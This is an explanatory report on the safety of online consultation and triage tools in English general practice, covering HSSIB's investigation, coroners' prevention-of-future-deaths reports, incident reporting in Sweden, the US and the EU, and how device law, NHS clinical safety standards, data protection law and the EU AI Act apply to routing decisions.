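HSSIB published *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* in 2024, after patients and practice staff raised concerns about the tools. Investigators searched the national system for serious incidents and coroners' published reports. They held four focus groups with 35 patients and spoke to people from 16 practices or groups of practices, integrated care boards (the NHS bodies that plan and pay for local services) in seven regions, and five software developers. They also watched practices at work.

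The searches found very little about remote care, which includes telephone and video consultations. Of 50,870 serious incidents recorded on the national system from 2021 to 2023, 469 (0.9%) were from general practice. Only 18 descriptions mentioned remote care. Seven coroners' reports on deaths between 2018 and 2023 raised concerns about it.

Staff at the practices HSSIB investigators visited described cases in which online tools had harmed patients or could have, and acknowledged that they hadn't always reported them. HSSIB concluded that practices under-report incidents and may also fail to recognise them.

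Gyberg and colleagues cite research that put significant preventable harm in UK primary care at 35.6 cases per 100,000 patients a year. For the roughly 60 million people registered with GPs in England, that would be about 21,000 cases a year. In 2021, the national system received 219 reports of serious incidents in general practice, about 1% of that number. Many of the 21,000 cases would not have met the definition of a serious incident, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap.

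HSSIB's evidence can't show how often online tools cause harm, because the people HSSIB spoke to were not a random sample and its investigators did not check every story against medical records. The evidence is more useful for identifying the kinds of harm that occur, including harm to patients who never manage to submit a request and so don't appear in a triage log.

Some patients could not read well enough to use the tools, had no suitable phone or could not afford the internet. Practices had told some of them to ask a relative to fill in the form, which meant disclosing private problems. Others wrongly believed that their practice no longer accepted phone calls or visits. Patients described going to an emergency department instead, or going without care.

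Even people who could use the tools were sometimes too late. Several practices closed the online form early or capped the number of requests to cope with demand, and patients said a cap could be reached within minutes. Investigators watched a father arrive at a practice at 9:30 after coming home from a night shift to find his son unwell. The receptionist directed him to the online tool, but he had already tried it and it had closed. There were no appointments left, so she told him to call 111.

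Several of the tools HSSIB saw used AI to advise on triage, and staff varied in how well they understood what it did and how accurate it was. National bodies and academics told the investigators it was unclear whether some of this software counted as a medical device. HSSIB did not attribute any particular injury to AI.

It recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools and develop ways to ensure that integrated care boards support practices in introducing them. It also advised national bodies to help practices report incidents involving the tools.

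In its response to the first recommendation in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England agreed that an evaluation could be important but said it had no funding to carry one out itself. It had reviewed the safety checks on one online consultation tool and found them robust by its current procedures, which is a narrower test than finding out what happens to patients. It planned to explore ways of commissioning an evaluation and to introduce better reviews of products already in use, both by autumn 2025, and to publish new digital safety standards by autumn 2026.

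HSSIB dates the response to November 2024, but the text mentions the plan to abolish NHS England, which the government announced in March 2025, so someone must have revised it later. The response includes a warning that the reorganisation could affect the work. In its log, HSSIB lists these actions as plans and records none as complete. The Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation will cover some of the same issues for AI triage, but most practices use tools outside that evaluation.

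### A delayed skin cancer diagnosis

In one case HSSIB found in the national system, several ordinary weaknesses combined. A patient visited their practice with a skin problem they feared was cancer. Staff told them to fill in the online form, where they mentioned a history of skin cancer. Administrative staff triaged the request the next day. A GP then phoned the patient and made a non-urgent referral to a skin clinic. HSSIB describes the referral as appropriate for the type of cancer the GP suspected.

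While the patient waited, the problem got worse and showed signs of a more aggressive cancer. The patient sent a second request but didn't mention the earlier skin cancer. Administrative staff assumed the clinic was already dealing with it and marked the request as routine. At an appointment two weeks later, a GP suspected the more aggressive cancer and made an urgent referral. The patient needed complex surgery.

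HSSIB did not investigate the case, but the local investigator described what had contributed to it, including weaknesses in the form's design. A question about previous cancer, or about whether a known problem had changed, might have brought out the missing fact. HSSIB does not give the form's wording, so it's unclear whether it included a similar question.

The patient had already given the practice this history in the first request. The local investigator pointed to how the tool worked with other systems to show earlier contacts and past illness. If the software had displayed the two requests side by side, the patient's omission of the history from the second would have mattered much less.

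The staff triage was a separate failure. The second request described a worsening lesion, which was reason for a clinician to look at it whatever the patient's history. A rule sending all worsening symptoms to a clinician could have caught the case even with the same form and the same gap in the record. The practice was using the tool to manage its workload during a staff shortage, so administrators may have felt pressure to protect the GPs' time. HSSIB's account mentions no AI, and people made both triage decisions.

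### What coroners have found

In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that someone should act to prevent further deaths must write a report to whoever has the power to do so (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The coroner should send the report within ten working days of the inquest, according to MDU Journal's *Inquests and prevention of future deaths reports*. Recipients have 56 days to explain what they will do or why they will do nothing, and the coroner can't force them to change anything.

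HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counts 11 such reports since 2015 that raised concerns about NHS Pathways, which handles more than 2.5 million assessments a month. These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because coroners see only some deaths and no injuries. A death from known heart disease, like the one Alan might have had, may never reach them because a doctor can certify the cause.

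Roman Barr, aged 22, died of an asthma attack in December 2023 after three calls to the ambulance service. The call handler never learned that his lips had turned bluish. Roman had mixed ethnicity and darker skin, and his father did not understand the scripted question about whether he was "a deathly colour". The coroner, Linda Lee (2026), in *Roman Barr*, found that clearer wording would probably have led to the highest priority, with an ambulance expected in about ten minutes, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have prevented his death. A review had recommended changing the question, but the people responsible for NHS Pathways did not accept the recommendation. The call handler was a person reading a fixed script, so no AI was involved.

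Muluembet Yohanes, aged 53, had surgery on 24 January 2025 to remove a tumour from her pituitary gland, just below the brain. The hospital told her to get immediate help if she vomited more than once. Her son rang 111 on 31 January because she kept vomiting, and the call handler recorded the operation as a "head injury". This mistake raised her priority, but the clinician who phoned back advised care at home, and nobody asked what the hospital had told her to watch for. She had a seizure the next morning, caused by low sodium, and later died. In *Muluembet Yohanes Prevention of future deaths report*, Melanie Lee (2026) could not say whether earlier treatment would have saved her. The coroner's account involves NHS Pathways' fixed questions and human decisions, not AI.

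The London Ambulance Service told the coroner that it had already asked NHS Pathways to mention neurosurgery in its guidance on vomiting and head injuries. NHS England (2026) replied that the Pathways team formally received the case on 30 July 2026, 17 months after the death. The team reviewed it the next day and declined the change, because the system sorts patients by symptoms and can't list every operation. It pointed to an existing route for patients with a discharge plan, and promised to review how it trains staff to use that route. It also noted that the vomiting questions include one about operations in the last seven days. Yohanes's son first rang seven days after her operation, and again on the eighth day.

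The coroner's concern in Kenneth Cully's case was about software that played no part in his death. Cully, aged 82, bled to death from his foot in September 2025 while waiting for an ambulance. The call taker used a scripted product called the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System. The Yorkshire Ambulance Service later switched to NHS Pathways, checked how it would handle a similar call, and found that it included no question about whether the bleeding was under control. The coroner reported this gap in *Kenneth Cully* (Harris, 2026), although she found that a higher priority would not have saved him because the nearest ambulance was too far away. A reader told only that "the triage software" had failed could easily have blamed the wrong product. The report does not mention AI.

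On 31 August 2024, Chloe Ellis told NHS 111 online that she had chest and back pain, was breathless and took a contraceptive pill. The algorithm flagged a possible blood clot in her lung but did not show her this. It correctly sent her to an emergency department, but staff at Dewsbury hospital could not see the online assessment and didn't ask about the pill. They diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home, and she died three days later. Longstaff (2025), in *Chloe Ellis*, found that she would probably have survived if staff had known about the pill. He describes an algorithm but gives no indication that it used machine learning, and NHS 111 online runs on Pathways' rules.

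Longstaff heard that the local integrated care board could have paid for emergency staff to see online assessments but had not. Healthcare Management's *Failure to share information led to woman's death* quotes the board's reply that it doesn't directly commission NHS 111 online. Both can be true, and together they show how it can become unclear who is responsible for a gap between two services.

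Mark Simpson, aged 59, lost a chance of help after NHS 111 sent details of his call to his GP practice. He was already waiting for a heart clinic appointment when he rang 111 on 19 September 2025 and reported about seven hours of chest pain. NHS 111 advised him to call 999 if the pain got dramatically worse or he became breathless, and sent the practice a detailed summary. A member of staff with no medical training read it but did not pass it to a doctor, and nobody added it to his record. Staff at the practice saw him on 29 September and 20 October without knowing about the call. He died of heart disease on 22 October.

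Wilson (2026), in *Mark Simpson*, treats the lost summary as a risk to future patients but does not find that it caused Simpson's death. He connects the death most closely with an earlier failure, when a consultant who had not been fully trained in the referral process handled an urgent referral in a way that led others to treat it as routine. With an urgent appointment, Simpson would probably have had a scan that could have led to life-saving treatment. The report doesn't mention AI.

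Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice on 14 November 2023 to say he was having trouble breathing. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later he was found dead at home from pneumonia. Mutch (2024), in *Allan Hamilton*, found that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he wrote. She also found that the practice had no system for tracking such emails and no clear system for triaging them.

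In its *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024), The Pike Practice disputes part of this, saying that it never encouraged patients to use email for medical problems and that it had separate online triage tools. Its automatic reply had promised an answer within 48 hours and directed patients to the online form for appointments, but did not tell anyone with breathing problems to call 999. The practice has since added that warning and a monthly audit of response times. No AI or triage algorithm assessed Hamilton's email, which arrived by a route that staff did not treat as a medical one.

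The same company, SSP Health, also runs the practice involved in the 2022 death of Hailey Thompson, a toddler with sepsis. Pulse's *Coroner concerns over large GP provider’s use of ‘call centres’* reports that the coroner was worried about remote call centres and unclear triage guidance for staff, which are human and organisational problems.

The lack of an AI case among these reports is weak evidence that AI triage is safe. Relatively few practices have used it, inquests can take years, and a coroner can mention AI only if a witness knows it was used.

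### Reporting in Sweden, the United States and the EU

Swedish care providers have a stricter duty under lex Maria, which requires them to investigate serious events and report them to the national inspectorate. The rule covers near misses and applies to local health centres as well as hospitals. But the reports can lack useful detail, which was the main reason Ilicki and colleagues left more than half of those they collected out of their symptom checker test.

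Many safety problems also end before they become reportable. Gyberg and colleagues held their interviews in January 2024 at a regional digital service with about 50,000 consultations a year. The service had tried three triage tools in two years: one with AI-driven questions, one with fixed rules that adapted to the answers, and a plain questionnaire. It had dropped one of them over safety concerns soon after introducing it. Gyberg and colleagues don't name that tool in their description of the service, so the withdrawal isn't evidence for or against AI.

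Staff described three kinds of safety work: correcting the tool's simplified view of a patient, working around technical faults, and making up for organisational changes that sent people to the wrong professional. One staff member complained that the questions left "no grey area" for clinical experience. The study can't show how common these problems are, because only ten people took part and the service's manager chose whom the researchers could approach. But it is evidence that a service can withdraw a tool it judges unsafe and leave no public record of why.

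In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury, but doctors' offices, the settings most like English GP practices, have no such duty. The agency publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. England has no equivalent public database of individual LFPSE entries. A search of MAUDE can show that a product has failed in a certain way, but not how often, because nobody knows how many events go unreported or how many patients used the product.

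Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 will also require the provider of such a system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident and, until it has informed the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

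The Act also requires a service that discovers a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, which would close the gap in Alan's timeline. But for AI systems that are already medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. An ordinary case of under-triage by such a tool would be reported through the medical device system instead.

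### Identifying the tool and the fault

Incident reports often don't name the software because the person writing them doesn't know what it was. A patient may tell an emergency department doctor only that "the app" told him to stay at home. He saw only the NHS App, but one company may have written the questions, another the urgency model, and a regional team the directory entries for local services such as pharmacies. His GP practice knows which product it uses but may not know which version was running at the time, since suppliers can update software without any visible change.

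Incident reporting forms don't always help reporters identify the triage tool involved. A nurse can copy a physical device's model and serial number from its casing, but identifying the software behind an online triage result requires a release number, a model version and the practice's settings, and the patient's screen may show none of them. If the form has no separate fields for these details, reporters have to describe the tool in free text. HSSIB had to find its 18 remote-care cases by searching such descriptions, and would have missed any described only as "delayed diagnosis".

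The simplest remedy is for the tool to attach a request number to every message and summary. Anyone could copy that number into any form, and the supplier could use it to look up the tool's version, the questions and the answers.

To tell one kind of fault from another, an investigator has to establish where the right information stopped.

| What the evidence shows | Where to look | Likely fault |
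|---|---|---|
| The tool gave a low urgency for answers that clinicians consider urgent | The original answers, run again through the same version | Software |
| The tool never asked about the key symptom, or the patient misunderstood the question | The questions as the patient saw them, and the patient's own account | Question design |
| The tool marked the request as urgent but nobody opened it | Times of arrival, first opening and reply, with the staff rota | Staffing or working practices |
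| The patient tried to ask for help and couldn't | The form's opening hours and caps, failed attempts, phone records | Access |
| The result was right but the next service never saw it | Transfer logs and the receiving service's records | Handover |

More than one row can apply. For each fault, the investigator should ask whether the patient would still have been harmed if that fault alone had been absent. In Ellis's case, the algorithm worked, and either a shared record or one question from hospital staff might have saved her. A better triage engine would not have helped Hamilton, because his request never reached one.

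Staffing faults and software faults are easy to confuse. If Alan's request waited six hours, the practice may have been short of staff, or the tool may have put him at the bottom of the list. The investigator needs to know how long other requests took that day. If staff answered every urgent request within an hour and only routine ones waited, the tool's low urgency rating probably caused Alan's delay.

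Some of this evidence disappears quickly. By the time Alan's GP contacts the supplier on 24 March, three weeks after his request, the supplier may have released a new version that handles his answers correctly. Unless it kept the old version, the supplier could not reproduce the fault by running his answers again, and might conclude that there had never been one.

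## What the law requires of the tool and of the service using it

In Great Britain, the rules for a triage tool depend heavily on what it tells the patient. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating illness. Under the MHRA's *Appendix 1*, the regulator's guidance on symptom checkers, software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or A&E, is unlikely to be a device. Software that narrows down the conditions matching a patient's symptoms, or shows how likely each one is, may be a device.

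A symptom checker that counts as a medical device is normally in Class I, the lowest risk class. For this class, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. If the software "allows direct diagnosis", it is in Class IIa, and an independent organisation called an approved body has to assess it before sale. In products for the public, an indicative diagnosis may be enough for Class IIa.

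The table applies this guidance to three messages that Alan, the invented patient with heart trouble, might see.

| What the tool tells Alan | Likely status | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "See a pharmacist" | Probably not a device | Nobody, under device law |
| A short list of conditions that fit, with the serious ones flagged | Probably a device, Class I | The manufacturer |
| "You probably have indigestion. See a pharmacist" | Device, possibly Class IIa | An approved body |

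"See a pharmacist" sends Alan to the same wrong place whether or not the screen shows a diagnosis. A supplier could therefore avoid an outside check by removing the diagnosis, without making the route any safer. Alan would also have less information to help him question the route.

The guidance covers software for the public. Software that advises staff can also be a medical device. CMS's *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*, a law firm's commentary, notes that professionals increasingly rely on such software without looking at the raw data. Visiba Triage gives clinicians a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, so it would probably count as a device and could well be in Class IIa. NHS Pathways, which can send an ambulance, is in Class I.

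The MHRA last updated its software guidance in July 2023, according to *Medical devices* (2014), the MHRA page that hosts it, so the guidance has not changed since HSSIB's investigators were told that the status of some tools was unclear.

Great Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. The EU usually puts triage software in Class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. A tool sold in both Sweden and England may therefore have passed an assessment that a tool sold only in England could skip.

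### Reform of the British rules

In May 2026, the MHRA published draft regulations that would bring many of Britain's device classes closer to the EU's. Software, however, would generally stay in Class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The law firm expects ministers to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, says general medical devices would have three more years to comply. Some triage tools could therefore remain under the old rules until mid-2030, two years after the NHS App tool is due to reach every user.

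Two of the proposals would help with problems in triage. Under the first, every device would carry a unique identifier for its manufacturer and model, plus production details such as a serial number. This would make it easier to name the right product in an incident report, if patients and staff can see the identifier. Under the second, manufacturers could agree a change control plan with an approved body, listing the updates they expect to make, and then make those updates without repeating full certification. But a Class I tool doesn't need certification, so the plan would not add an outside check on its updates unless the tool moved to a higher class.

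The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body set up by the MHRA in September 2025, identified the lack of outside checks as a weakness. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found regulators know too little about the risks and benefits of the many AI products whose makers put them in Class I themselves. Some of these products may need more oversight before anyone uses them. The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, which could settle whether tools that only signpost count as one.

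MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says the Commission recommends staged authorisation for new AI models, and compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and be given wider permission once it had performed safely with real patients. In triage, for example, a clinician might check every result at first, and the tool might then route only sore throats and coughs without that check. The Commission also recommends monitoring devices for as long as they are in use and fining manufacturers that break the rules. It would also let the public search for incidents involving a particular product, which would be a considerable change for England.

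The Commission's evidence is better on what people want from regulation than on how well tools perform. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done to monitor products after sale. These respondents chose to take part and are probably more concerned about regulation than the public as a whole.

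The government published its response on 6 October 2026. The MHRA accepted all 44 recommendations and set ten priorities for the next year, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The response did not immediately change the law, so triage tools in Class I remained in Class I.

Parliament is also considering amendments to the Health Bill that would let ministers create a licensing system for devices. Mondaq's *Broad Changes To MHRA Proposed Under UK Health Bill* explains that the MHRA could then license devices itself, a job approved bodies do now. The details of the system would come later.

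### England's two clinical safety standards

England's clinical safety standards apply to health IT systems generally, so a tool that falls outside medical device law still has to meet them if the health service uses it. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a GP practice. Both are mandatory, and Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the Health and Social Care Act 2012 as their legal basis. A manufacturer that already follows ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, must also comply with DCB0129, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice service.

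Each organisation has to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who oversees two main documents. The hazard log lists the ways the system could harm a patient, and the clinical safety case sets out the argument, with evidence from the log and from testing, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and controls to monitoring, with timestamps or version numbers.

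The supplier passes its safety case to the practice, which then has to assess the risks in its own setting. A practice whose staff read requests within an hour has a different risk from one that leaves them overnight, even if both use the same software. A small practice is unlikely to employ its own clinical safety officer and may depend on its integrated care board for one.

The table shows an invented entry for one of the most serious hazards in triage.

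| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Emergency symptoms routed to a pharmacy |
| Possible causes | The patient uses the wrong word for a symptom; a red-flag question doesn't appear; the engine gives the answers too little weight; the directory lists a pharmacy for the wrong clinical need |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, leading to death or permanent injury |
| Risk before controls | Severity major, likelihood medium: 3 out of 5 |
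| Supplier's controls | Any discomfort between jaw and navel that gets worse with activity blocks the pharmacy route; every pharmacy message lists symptoms that need a 999 call |
| Practice's controls | A nurse reads pharmacy results for patients over 40 within an hour; local pharmacists have a direct line to the duty GP |
| Evidence | Replayed incidents, seeded cases, timestamps showing when nurses opened requests |
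| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood very low: 2 out of 5 |
| Owner and next review | Clinical safety officer; after any update or incident, and at least every six months |

The scores come from a grid that organisations commonly use with the standards, which combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood. A single death counts as "major", and the likelihoods run from "very low" to "very high". A score of 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit, while a score of 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. A major harm scores 3 at both medium and low likelihood, so controls that reduced the likelihood from medium to low would not change the score.

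The grid rates likelihood in words, which don't show how often the hazard occurs. Suppose that without controls, the tool would send 10 emergencies to a pharmacy in every 100,000 requests. The supplier's rule about activity catches six, and nurses and pharmacists catch half of the remaining four, which leaves two. A practice with 770 online requests a month would expect one such case about every five years and could reasonably call the likelihood very low. But if the same tool had handled all 8.6 million online requests in England in February 2026, there would have been about 170 cases that month. The supplier and the practice could therefore reasonably give the same risk different scores.

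The calculation is also too optimistic if it relies on the later checks working equally well on every case. The four emergencies that get past the supplier's rule are probably those in which the patient gave the least information. Alan might tell the pharmacist he has "indigestion", as he told the app. If nurses and pharmacists catch only one of the four, three remain instead of two.

A log can list a control that does little in practice. The nurse's check might not happen during a staff shortage, or the nurse might accept whatever the tool suggests. A service should therefore test whether each control works, using evidence like that in the entry, and lower the risk score only if it does.

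NHS England is revising both standards. Its consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. No replacement appears to have been published by early October, so the existing versions still apply. NHS England's target of autumn 2026 leaves little time to analyse the responses and write the new standards.

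### Whether routing is an automated decision

UK data protection law gives people extra rights when a significant decision about them is "solely automated", meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules, and the new version took effect on 5 February 2026.

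The Act relaxed the rules for most personal data but kept tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data. A service can use health data to make a significant, solely automated decision only if the patient has given explicit consent or if two conditions are met: there is a substantial public interest, and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the patient or required or authorised by law. In either case, the service must also tell patients about the decision and let them give their views, have a person intervene, and contest the result.

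Whether the rules cover routing depends on how the service uses the tool. They very probably apply if Alan's practice won't give him an appointment because the software chose self-care and no member of staff looked at the case. Access to healthcare is a standard example of a significant effect in European guidance on the older version of these rules. If the app only advises self-care and Alan can still phone the practice, the supplier could argue that he makes the decision. But a patient who believes he has indigestion has no reason to phone, which weakens that argument.

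Smart Triage falls between these cases. It determines what kind of appointment a patient can book, without a check by staff, but the patient still gets an appointment. Whether that appointment is the same day or the next week could be significant for someone who is seriously ill but trivial for someone with a rash. No court appears to have decided how the rules apply to triage.

A nurse's quick click to approve a tool's result may not count as "meaningful" human involvement in the decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. British courts aren't bound by the ruling but can take it into account. A receptionist who accepts nearly every urgency rating is in a similar position to those lenders. A practice that records what staff saw and when they changed a result could more easily show that their involvement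 was meaningful.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act affects Swedish services and any British supplier that sells to them, but it doesn't cover a GP practice in England. A triage system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. An AI tool that sorts patients in an emergency department is clearly covered. It is less certain whether a tool for GP practices is covered, because it deals mostly with problems such as coughs and rashes but also decides which patients need an ambulance. Regulators could reasonably treat that decision as emergency triage, though a supplier might argue that the tool's main purpose is to book routine care.

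An AI system can also be high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Under the EU's device rules, most software whose results inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving some software down to Class I, where the manufacturer assesses its own product. A triage tool that moved down would no longer be high-risk on this basis, although it could still be high-risk under Annex III. Under the same proposal, most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

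Some triage software may not count as AI under the Act, because the definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That could leave out a checker like 1177 direkt's, which uses fixed questions and answers, even though it has many of the same hazards as a tool with a trained model.

Annex III also has an exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision. A form that sorts requests into medical and administrative ones might qualify. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a triage engine does this by using personal data to evaluate their health.

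The main duties for high-risk systems that bear on triage are in four articles:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (usually the supplier) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override its results |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
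| 26 | Deployer (such as a health centre) | Assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor its use, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on the system too much. The Ohio State and mammogram experiments suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The article also doesn't require anyone to check each result before it takes effect, so a service could route patients autonomously and still comply if staff can monitor the system and step in.

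The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many delayed cancer diagnoses, but other laws or the system's purpose may require keeping them longer. A Swedish health centre that deletes its logs after six months might therefore meet that minimum but still break another rule.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of product law, including medical devices. An emergency triage system that also counts as a medical device would presumably have to meet the earlier date.

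### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software for patients and software for clinicians differently. A law passed in 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from device regulation, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that advises patients can't use this exemption.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed part of its guidance on decision support software. Software that gives a clinician a single recommendation can now avoid enforcement if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Emergency triage is still hard to fit within this exemption, because a nurse who has to decide in seconds may have no time to review the tool's reasoning. The exemption also excludes software that analyses signals from the body, such as a tool that reads electrocardiograms,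 which record the heart's electrical activity.

Patient-facing triage tools fall under a separate FDA policy on software functions, last revised in 2022. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that asks users about their symptoms and recommends the most suitable type of health facility. Such a tool may legally be a device, but its maker would not normally need the FDA's permission to sell it. The result for Alan is much the same as under Britain's signposting guidance, since nobody outside the company has to test the tool before it directs him to a service. It is unclear how far a policy written with simple questionnaires in mind covers a language model that writes its own questions.

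The FDA appears not to have authorised the sale of any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In March 2026, the agency gave RecovryAI's app for patients "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale.

Consumer chatbots are harder to classify because a product's legal status depends on its intended use. A general chatbot that can answer questions about chest pain isn't automatically a medical device, and the FDA has noted that the large models underlying such products may not be devices either. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is intended to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that health chatbots meet the legal definition of a medical device and that the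 FDA should regulate them as such. It points out that, unlike older medical websites, these chatbots tailor their answers to records that users upload.

That argument is strong for a product that tells one particular person whether to go to hospital, but weaker for a general chatbot that occasionally gets a medical question, since regulating every such chatbot as a device would cover most of the market. In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed oversight of AI sold directly to consumers at its third meeting (*National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*).

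### No maximum error rate and no required override record

None of these rules appears to set an acceptable rate of under-triage. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions, but it sets no minimum for triage. Under DCB0129 and DCB0160, each organisation decides which risks to accept and explains why. Two practices could therefore use the same tool, measure the same number of missed emergencies and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, without either breaking the standards.

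A single legal limit on errors would have two problems. Suppliers could easily meet a limit on missed emergencies by sending far more patients to A&E, so it would need a matching limit on over-triage. The measured rate also depends on who uses the tool and which clinicians judge the cases. Regulators could still require every supplier to measure both errors in the same way and publish the results, which would let buyers compare products.

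The rules on override records have a similar gap. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs but leaves most of their content open. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those logs must identify the people who checked the result. Triage systems have no such list, so a log could show every answer Alan gave and still omit that a nurse changed the result, or why. The British standards require a record of hazards and controls, which is different from a record of what happened to each request.

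For now, a buyer can write these requirements into its contract. The National Commission recommends that contracts between suppliers and healthcare providers state who is responsible for each risk control, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. A practice could require the supplier to store the original disposition next to every later change, keep both for an agreed period and report missed emergencies by model version. A single practice has little power to insist on such terms, but NHS England could require them for every practice that uses the NHS App tool.

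## Who should review routing decisions, and how

No rule in force in England sets how many of a triage tool's results a person must check, so each service has to choose. Under full review, a clinician checks every result before it takes effect. Under flagged review, staff check only the results that the tool or a rule marks as uncertain or risky. A service can also let every result take effect immediately and have clinicians read a sample afterwards, or it can do no routine checking and wait for complaints, incident reports and hospital letters.

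Reviewing every routing decision takes a lot of clinician time. If a group of practices receives 200 requests a day and a clinician spends two minutes on each, the checks take 6 hours 40 minutes, which is most of a clinician's working day, or the time for 40 ten-minute appointments. Two minutes is enough to read a short summary but not to phone the patient. At five minutes each, the checks would take 16 hours 40 minutes.

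The table compares the four arrangements using invented figures. The tool gets 10 of the 200 results wrong, and staff notice 80% of the errors they see. The flags cover 40 results, including five of the errors. The auditors read ten randomly chosen results a day and spend five minutes on each.

| Arrangement | Staff time a day | Wrong routes stopped | Wrong routes that take effect | Found later by the check |
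|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 6 h 40 min | 8 | 2 | None |
| Flagged review | 1 h 20 min | 4 | 6 | None |
| Sample audit | 50 min | 0 | 10 | About 2 a week |
| No routine check | None | 0 | 10 | None |

Full review can stop only the errors a reviewer can see. If Alan, the invented patient with heart trouble, mentions tightness on the stairs, a clinician who reads his message may send an ambulance. But if he writes only "indigestion" and denies chest pain, she has the same misleading information as the tool unless she opens his medical record or phones him.

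The tool's own confidence is a poor basis for flagging results for review, as the psychiatric test of chatbots showed. A service could instead flag results by what would happen if they were wrong. For example, it could flag any self-care result for a patient over 40 whose discomfort gets worse with activity.

A sample audit mainly helps later patients, because it can reveal a faulty question or rule. It can also help a patient in the sample if the auditor reads the case soon enough. In one version of Alan's story, he had his heart attack two days after the tool's advice, so an auditor who read his request the next morning could have phoned him in time. But if the auditor read ten of 200 results, Alan's chance of being in the sample would have been one in 20.

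Having no routine check creates no extra work for the practice at first, but patients, emergency departments and whoever later has to work out what happened bear the consequences. A service can also combine arrangements, such as reviewing flagged results and auditing unflagged ones. In this example, that would take 2 hours 10 minutes a day, and the audit would show whether the flags were missing a particular kind of error.

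### What NHS England has promised for the NHS App

The pilot at Wealden Ridge appears to have used full review. HTN, drawing on information from the NHS Transformation Directorate, reports that the practice contacted patients about next steps only after a clinician had reviewed the tool's summary. Ragu Rajan, the senior partner, said the AI "doesn't replace clinical judgment". The University of Oxford's Intelligent Navigation project at the practice follows the same order. HTN doesn't report the reviewers' professions, how quickly they worked or how often they disagreed with the tool.

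Official statements about the wider rollout are less consistent. In May 2026, Clow and Hope promised clinical review but also presented a prototype in which no clinician appears. Alex, an invented 39-year-old with diabetes and a four-week cough, answers some questions in the app, and within a few minutes it has referred him for diagnostic tests and prompted him to book. The prototype is an early illustration rather than a specification, and a clinician might approve the referral out of sight, but would have to do so very quickly.

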